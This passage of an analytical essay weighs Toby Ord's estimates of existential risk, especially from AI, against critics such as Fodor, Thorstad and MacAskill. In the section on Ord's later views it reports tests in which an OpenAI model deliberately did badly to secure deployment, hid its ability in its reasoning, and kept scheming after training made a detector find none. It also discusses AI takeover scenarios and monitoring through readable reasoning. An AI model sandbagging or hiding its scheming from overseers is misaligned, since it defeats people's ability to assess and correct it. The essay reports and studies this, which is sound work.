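James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, puts the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. He multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

- 50 per cent that people develop AI able to outperform humans in essentially all activities within a century
- 10 per cent that this AI gains enough power to dominate humanity
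- 10 per cent that it has a reason to do so
- 10 per cent that it causes extinction or keeps control permanently

Fodor and Ord agree on the first number. They disagree only about the chance of catastrophe afterwards, which Ord puts at 20 per cent and Fodor at 0.1 per cent.

Fodor doubts that intelligence brings power. Hitler and Stalin were not the most intelligent people of their generation, and they gained power by taking over existing institutions and winning followers, which he thinks would be hard for a machine without a body. He also thinks Ord assumes a machine that maximises a reward, whereas humans often settle for what is good enough or follow habits. And if a machine did take control, its values might change over time, as human values have, so its rule need not be a permanent disaster.

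The first of these objections is partly about the meaning of a word. Ord includes communication and teamwork among the abilities that put humans in charge, and Fodor supposes a machine that surpasses humans in essentially all activities, which would include political scheming. Fodor therefore needs a further reason to give the machine only a 10 per cent chance of gaining power. Its lack of a body is one reason, but a weak one if it can hire people.

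Fodor's method is more transparent than a single number, but its result is very sensitive to the chances he multiplies. Three chances of 10 per cent give 1 in 1,000, while three of 58 per cent give roughly Ord's 1 in 5. Neither Fodor nor Ord has measured any of these chances. Fodor says that his estimates should not be taken very seriously and that he gives them mainly to show how far he disagrees.

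Fodor also argued that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was fundamentally limited because it needed vast amounts of data and did not generalise well from one task to another. He thought simulating a human brain might be an easier route to general intelligence. Later progress has undermined this part of his case. Language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, now work across a wide range of subjects. Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord was impressed when an AI system disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related.

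### What counts as unaligned AI

Aird's main complaint is that Ord never says exactly which dangers his 1 in 10 estimate covers. *The Precipice* concentrates on an AI system that seizes control. But AI could also cause a catastrophe by making a mistake while trying to follow instructions, by obeying a would-be dictator, or by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. Ord mentions some alternatives to a takeover, including deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines, but doesn't say whether he counted them. Aird points out that if Ord left them out, his own views imply a total risk from AI above 1 in 10.

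In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord distinguished four main scenarios: a takeover by misaligned AI, a takeover by people who use AI, the use of AI to make extremely destructive weapons such as engineered viruses, and a slow loss of human power as machines earn a growing share of the world's money. He said he did not know which was the most dangerous, and that some remedies for one would make others worse. This list is clearer than the book's, but it makes the table harder to add up. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, the catastrophe could fit under engineered pandemics or AI, and counting it in both rows would exaggerate the total.

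### The nuclear precedent

Torres, who prefers to date the change in humanity's situation to 1954, has suggested that fears of extinction by AI may prove as overblown as the fear that hydrogen bombs would kill everyone. Many eminent scientists shared the earlier fear. If they could misjudge an existing weapon, people can certainly misjudge machines that have not been built.

Ord agrees that fallout from even the largest Cold War arsenals could not have caused extinction. But he thinks the people who worried about the bomb between 1945 and 1983 were not wildly mistaken. They saw that humans had acquired weapons thousands of times more powerful than any before, and suspected that these might end humanity, though they did not yet know how. In his view, nuclear winter later supplied a possible mechanism.

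A weakness of this defence is that it makes the fear difficult to refute, since people can keep it after its original mechanism fails and wait decades for another. The defence also offers little support for ranking AI so far above nuclear weapons, since Ord now puts the nuclear danger at only 1 in 1,000. His better answer is that the two dangers differ in intent. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors because nobody would be hunting them, whereas a hostile AI system could respond to what its opponents did. Torres's comparison is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is not a confident prediction.

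### Ord's later views

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord noted that language models had replaced game-playing agents at the front of the field soon after the book appeared. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a text and does not inherently pursue goals, so the scenario he had concentrated on in the book no longer applied directly. These systems had also read vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong. He said the problem was now how to make them care about human values, rather than how to give them information about those values.

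But Ord also saw a new AI race among the world's largest companies. Microsoft had released a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist who had criticised it, and Ord feared that commercial pressure would make it harder for AI laboratories to stop when their systems became too dangerous. He welcomed the interest governments were taking. He called the overall picture "mixed" and gave no new risk estimates because none of his old ones, which he had rounded heavily, had changed much.

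By November 2025 Ord was more worried about the technology itself. *The Precipice* had called AI the most speculative of the major risks, but he now said it was "certainly less speculative". Companies had begun to train language models with reinforcement learning, which made them better at mathematics and programming but also more like the goal-seeking agents he had first worried about. He cited work on OpenAI's model o3 by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In some tests the model received information that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and it deliberately did badly. Its written reasoning showed that it was hiding its ability. Ord also described an experiment in which OpenAI tried to train this kind of scheming out of a model. By the end OpenAI's detector found no scheming, but the model was still scheming. Ord still considered AI the greatest risk, especially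 for this decade.

His other 2025 essays, listed on Forethought's *Toby Ord* page, are mostly about how AI systems scale and how reliably they complete tasks. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he estimates when AI will be powerful enough to take over if it were misaligned, and able to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for this transformative AI is 2038. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that it will arrive within five years, and an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive in between 3 and 100 years.

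That leaves only about a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than a century. In 2020 Ord gave a 50 per cent chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity in a similar span. The two thresholds differ, but they are close enough to raise a question about his 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from AI. If the chance of building such a system is now 90 per cent and the chance of losing control is still 20 per cent, the risk comes to 18 per cent. The original estimate would hold only if the chance of losing control had fallen to about 11 per cent.

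Ord's July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, offers some support for that belief. In it, he discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Under an older theory, a program might improve itself about a thousand times in a day and become superintelligent before anyone could intervene. Ord now considers such an explosion unlikely, though still credible. He thinks the gradual version that companies are pursuing looks "somewhat safer", because humans can inspect the systems and correct mistakes along the way.

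He still sees four dangers in it:

- AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety.
- A misaligned system may pass its own goals on to its successors, which would also weaken Fodor's hope that a machine's bad values might not last.
- Society may meet very powerful systems without first learning from weaker ones.
- A company with a small lead may turn it into an enormous one, which would encourage racing and concentrate power.

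Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can make a good case for lifting it.

### Current evidence and opinion

Ord's reasons for hope depend heavily on people being able to see what AI systems are doing. Most of these systems reason in ordinary language before they answer, which he calls an unplanned gift to safety researchers. He thinks that developing a technique that improved performance but made this reasoning unreadable could be the worst piece of research anyone has ever done.

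Developers could still give up this advantage. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord praised OpenAI for declining to train its models to make their written reasoning look better, because the reasoning would then stop being an accurate record. Researchers would have to rely on the numbers inside the network, which are much harder to interpret. He also told 80,000 Hours that a safety team might not notice a misaligned model building a misaligned successor. That possibility is a reason not to lower his 20 per cent estimate.

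Many people who build these systems now share Ord's concern. Ord recounts in *The Precipice Revisited* that in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and the heads of most of the major AI companies signed a short statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability, so it does not confirm Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, but it makes that estimate look less extreme than it did in 2020. Ord acknowledges that some bright people in the field still think the danger is overblown.

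A superintelligent system might not transform the world at once. Wiblin reports Ord's view that such a system might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to match experienced senior staff. That delay would give people more time to find mistakes and build defences, but unless they used the time well, it would do little to lower an estimate that covers a hundred years.

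## Whether the years since 1945 form one period

Ord puts existential risk at 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for this one, so about 94 per cent of the risk across the two centuries falls after 2000. Most of this century's risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics, neither of which was possible in 1945, and less than 1 per cent comes from nuclear war. Judging by these numbers alone, someone might date the start of the dangerous period to around 2000 and treat the Cold War as a prelude.

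Ord's best available reply is that the last century's risk of 1 in 100 was already about a hundred times the natural risk. That jump was the bigger one as a ratio, since risk has risen only about seventeenfold from the last century to this one. In percentage points, the second jump is far bigger, at nearly 16 points compared with 1. Ord defines the Precipice by comparing human risk with natural risk, so ratios matter more for his date. Percentage points are more useful to anyone choosing which danger to work on.

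Ord also traces the whole period to a single cause, which is that people "let our growth in power outstrip that of wisdom". If this continues, Ord expects the risk to rise each century. On this view the dangers of AI are a later stage of what began with the bomb. Historians often start a period long before its peak. The Industrial Revolution, for example, was well under way by 1830, when coal use was still small. In an essay on whether the present is a turning point, the philosopher William MacAskill notes that the whole world used less coal between 1770 and 1830 than a single American mine holds.

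Power outrunning wisdom is a rather loose cause, though. It had been happening long before 1945, so Ord still needs his threshold to say when the period began. The bomb also didn't lead to AI in the way it led to the hydrogen bomb, and people might still have built thinking machines if nobody had split the atom. Nuclear weapons and AI do have great-power rivalry in common. Ord told Fitch that this rivalry lay behind both the atomic bomb and the Cold War build-up, and that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's risk.

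### State risk and transition risk

Fitch, who interviewed Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, asked him about two kinds of danger. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, so people should end the condition quickly. A transition risk occurs once, during the change from one condition to another, so people should make the change carefully. Ord did not sort the dangers this way in his answer, but his estimates fit the two kinds quite well.

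Nuclear war is a state risk, so each year that countries keep missiles ready to fire adds a little to the total. If nearly all of Ord's 1 in 100 risk for the twentieth century was nuclear, that risk averaged about 1 in 5,500 a year over the 55 years after the Trinity test. His estimate for nuclear war over the next hundred years is about 1 in 100,000 a year. These figures imply that the nuclear danger has fallen a long way since the Cold War but is still ten times the natural risk. Human-caused risk would therefore still be over the threshold if AI and biotechnology had never appeared, which supports treating the years since 1945 as one period.

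The AI risk in Ord's table comes mostly from the transition in which people build systems more capable than themselves and either keep control of them or lose it. Almost none of this risk arose between 1945 and 2000. The transition is now under way, but its timing is very uncertain, and Ord argues that because experts still disagree, everyone should allow for a broad range of possible dates.

A state risk has a natural starting date, because it begins when the dangerous condition does. For nuclear weapons that is 1945, even if the risk was tiny at first. If AI were the only danger, the period would begin much later. The Trinity test carried a transition risk, the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, which lasted a few seconds. It also began the state risk from the bomb's existence, which has continued ever since.

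The two kinds of risk also call for opposite policies, which is a problem if an aligned AI could help to end the state risks. Excluding AI, the risks in Ord's table add up to about 9 per cent a century, or a little under 1 per cent a decade. Delaying AI by ten years would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about one percentage point.

### How long the period can last

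Ord thinks the Precipice will last no more than a few centuries, because humanity could not survive many centuries at this level of risk and will either reduce it or destroy itself. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries would be (5/6)ⁿ, which is about 48 per cent for four centuries and 16 per cent for ten. Ord expects the risk to rise if nobody acts, which would lower these chances.

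Even if the bomb started the Precipice, this argument depends on the later risks from AI and engineered pandemics to make the period short. If the risk stayed at the twentieth century's 1 in 100 per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 69 centuries, and a period that long would hardly be brief.

Ord thinks humanity will probably get through the Precipice, partly because people can address risks that come from human action. That shows a good outcome is possible, but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

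### Why the ending matters more than the beginning

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that believing in a high risk usually weakens the case for reducing it. David Thorstad, a philosopher who was then at Oxford, starts from a model that Ord himself devised with Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

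v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 1 in 6, the future is worth only five centuries. At 1 in 1,000 it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leave later risks unchanged. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century and of the future after it, which together come to v/r. The cut raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Multiplying the two gives

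fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but less of a future to save. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent gains half a century, as does halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. Even removing this century's risk altogether gains just one century. A cut of a fixed size gains less when the risk is high. Going from 20 to 19 per cent gains a twentieth of a century, while going from 2 to 1 per cent gains half of one.

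Thorstad tries several ways of making the gain larger. If each century is worth more than the last, in proportion to its number, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk still gains only half of *v*. Cutting the risk by 10 per cent in every future century at once gains five-ninths of *v*. The change that helps most is the time of perils hypothesis, which says that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level if humanity survives. If the danger lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and the safe future after it is worth *S*, the gain is

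fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The second part can be enormous. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 during the dangerous period and 1 in 10,000 afterwards, which is Ord's estimate of natural risk. The safe future is then worth 9,999 centuries, and the formula gives these results for removing the whole of this century's risk:

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
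| 1 century | 83% | 1,667v |
| 4 centuries | 48% | 965v |
| 10 centuries | 16% | 324v |
| 20 centuries | 3% | 53v |
| No end | 0% | 1v |

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to stay alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

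The formula does not include the date on which the danger began, so moving the start of the Precipice from 1945 to 1954 would not change the gain from reducing risk today. If Ord gave up the belief that the period will end in safety, however, the gain would fall from 1,667 centuries to one. His practical argument therefore depends more on that prediction than on the Trinity test.

### Whether the danger will fall

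Thorstad doubts the prediction. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests risk will rise. Risk would also have to fall very steeply, by a factor of nearly 1,700, to reach 1 in 10,000.

Ord relies on wisdom to end the Precipice. He thinks humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, and eventually reach "existential security", where lasting safeguards protect its future. He suggested to Fitch that legislatures could reserve seats for people who represent future generations. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. He accepts that such institutions can make governments more patient, but doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect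 if the whole world united, so Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge. Even if the risk fell by the same factor, it would still be 1 in 120, down from 1 in 6.

He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Under some assumptions, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas Ord's largest risks come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend optimally, although each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety. And safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also steer them towards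 it.

Settling other planets would protect people mainly against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. Thorstad does not think a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. The distances between stars might give better protection, but only after many millennia. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of the subject, though he too suspects that humanity is "stuffed" in the long run without "a real game-changer".

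These are good reasons to doubt that safety will arrive by itself, but weaker reasons to reject Ord's conclusion, because the gain is so large if he is right. Someone who gave the time of perils hypothesis a 1 per cent chance, and otherwise expected the risk to stay at 1 in 6 for ever, would still value removing this century's risk at nearly 18 centuries. In his first paper, Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false". In the later version, *High risk, low reward*, he says only that it is not well supported, and grants that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable without being astronomically so.

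The risk does not have to fall suddenly either, as long as it starts falling soon and keeps falling. Thorstad's model keeps the risk constant until the last dangerous century and then drops it in one step, which makes a long period look hopeless. If the risk instead halved every century from 1 in 6, it would take eleven centuries to reach 1 in 10,000, but humanity would have about a 70 per cent chance of surviving that long. Removing this century's risk would then gain about 1,400 centuries.

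The largest gap in Thorstad's case concerns AI. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. He had reason to avoid such a big subject, but AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk, and if it is a transition risk, much of that share should disappear once the transition is over. That alone would not be enough, because the other 9 per cent or so would remain, and at that rate the future is worth only about ten centuries. AI would also have to reduce the other dangers, and the single authority would have to avoid becoming the kind of permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

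### MacAskill's doubts and Ord's reply

The present could be a time of perils without being exceptionally important. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures a time's influence by how much good people can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then, rather than investing it for later. A period of high risk would not be influential in this sense if nobody could do much about the risk.

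MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, gives two arguments against the view that people today are among the most influential who will ever live. The first starts from the number of people who may be still to come. If there are a hundred trillion, a person picked at random has a 1 in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. For a medical trial that just passes the usual statistical test, the result is only about three times as likely if the effect is real. MacAskill compares the claim to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order, which is more likely to mean that nobody shuffled the pack than that the order came up by chance.

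His second argument is that people learn, so if knowledge continues to grow, people in the coming centuries should be able to do more good than people now. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and had no idea how to help the distant future, and so would have done better to leave money to later generations. Even in 1970, nobody had heard of nuclear winter.

Ord objected to the first argument in comments on an early version of the essay. He pointed out that extinction can happen only once, so an early catastrophe prevents all later ones, and the starting probability should be higher for early centuries than for late ones. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if an event of unknown probability has not happened in *n* trials, its chance of happening in the next is 1/(n + 2). After 2,000 centuries of human history, that gives about 1 in 2,000 for a decisive event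 in the next century. Ord prefers a variant that gives about 1 in 4,000. But he would count people rather than centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on the variant. Ordinary evidence could then raise it above 10 per cent.

MacAskill replied that the answer depends too much on where one starts counting, and that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. He also thinks it odd to treat "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". These are fair complaints about Ord's numbers, but the two men were partly asking different questions. MacAskill asked about influence, while Ord asked about the chance of a catastrophe or some other permanent change. Ord's question is the one that bears on the Precipice. Ord also noticed that MacAskill's argument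 seems to make extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence, because it assumes the vast future that extinction would prevent. Mogensen (2023) criticised both of MacAskill's arguments in a published reply, *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, and found his definition of influence ambiguous.

MacAskill did accept that the present era is unusual. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times the world's present output, so growth this fast must be brief. He thought the most influential people might well live within the next few thousand years. That is compatible with a Precipice lasting a few centuries, but fast growth began about 250 years ago, and this argument gives no reason to date the start of the period to 1945.

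He has since become much less sceptical. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that detailed reasoning about particular technologies had predicted the pandemic, solar power and AI better than his broad argument from history had. He now thought human-level AI was a serious possibility within three to five years, though he admitted that expert forecasters did not share many of his views. He also thought the next five to ten years were special because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

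This is more a reason to think the present matters than a reason to group it with 1945. MacAskill links the two through his worry that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade while human institutions moved no faster. If the last hundred years had passed at that speed, he said, the Manhattan Project would have started three months before Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. According to MacAskill, Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought the Americans would probably have taken much greater risks with 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days.
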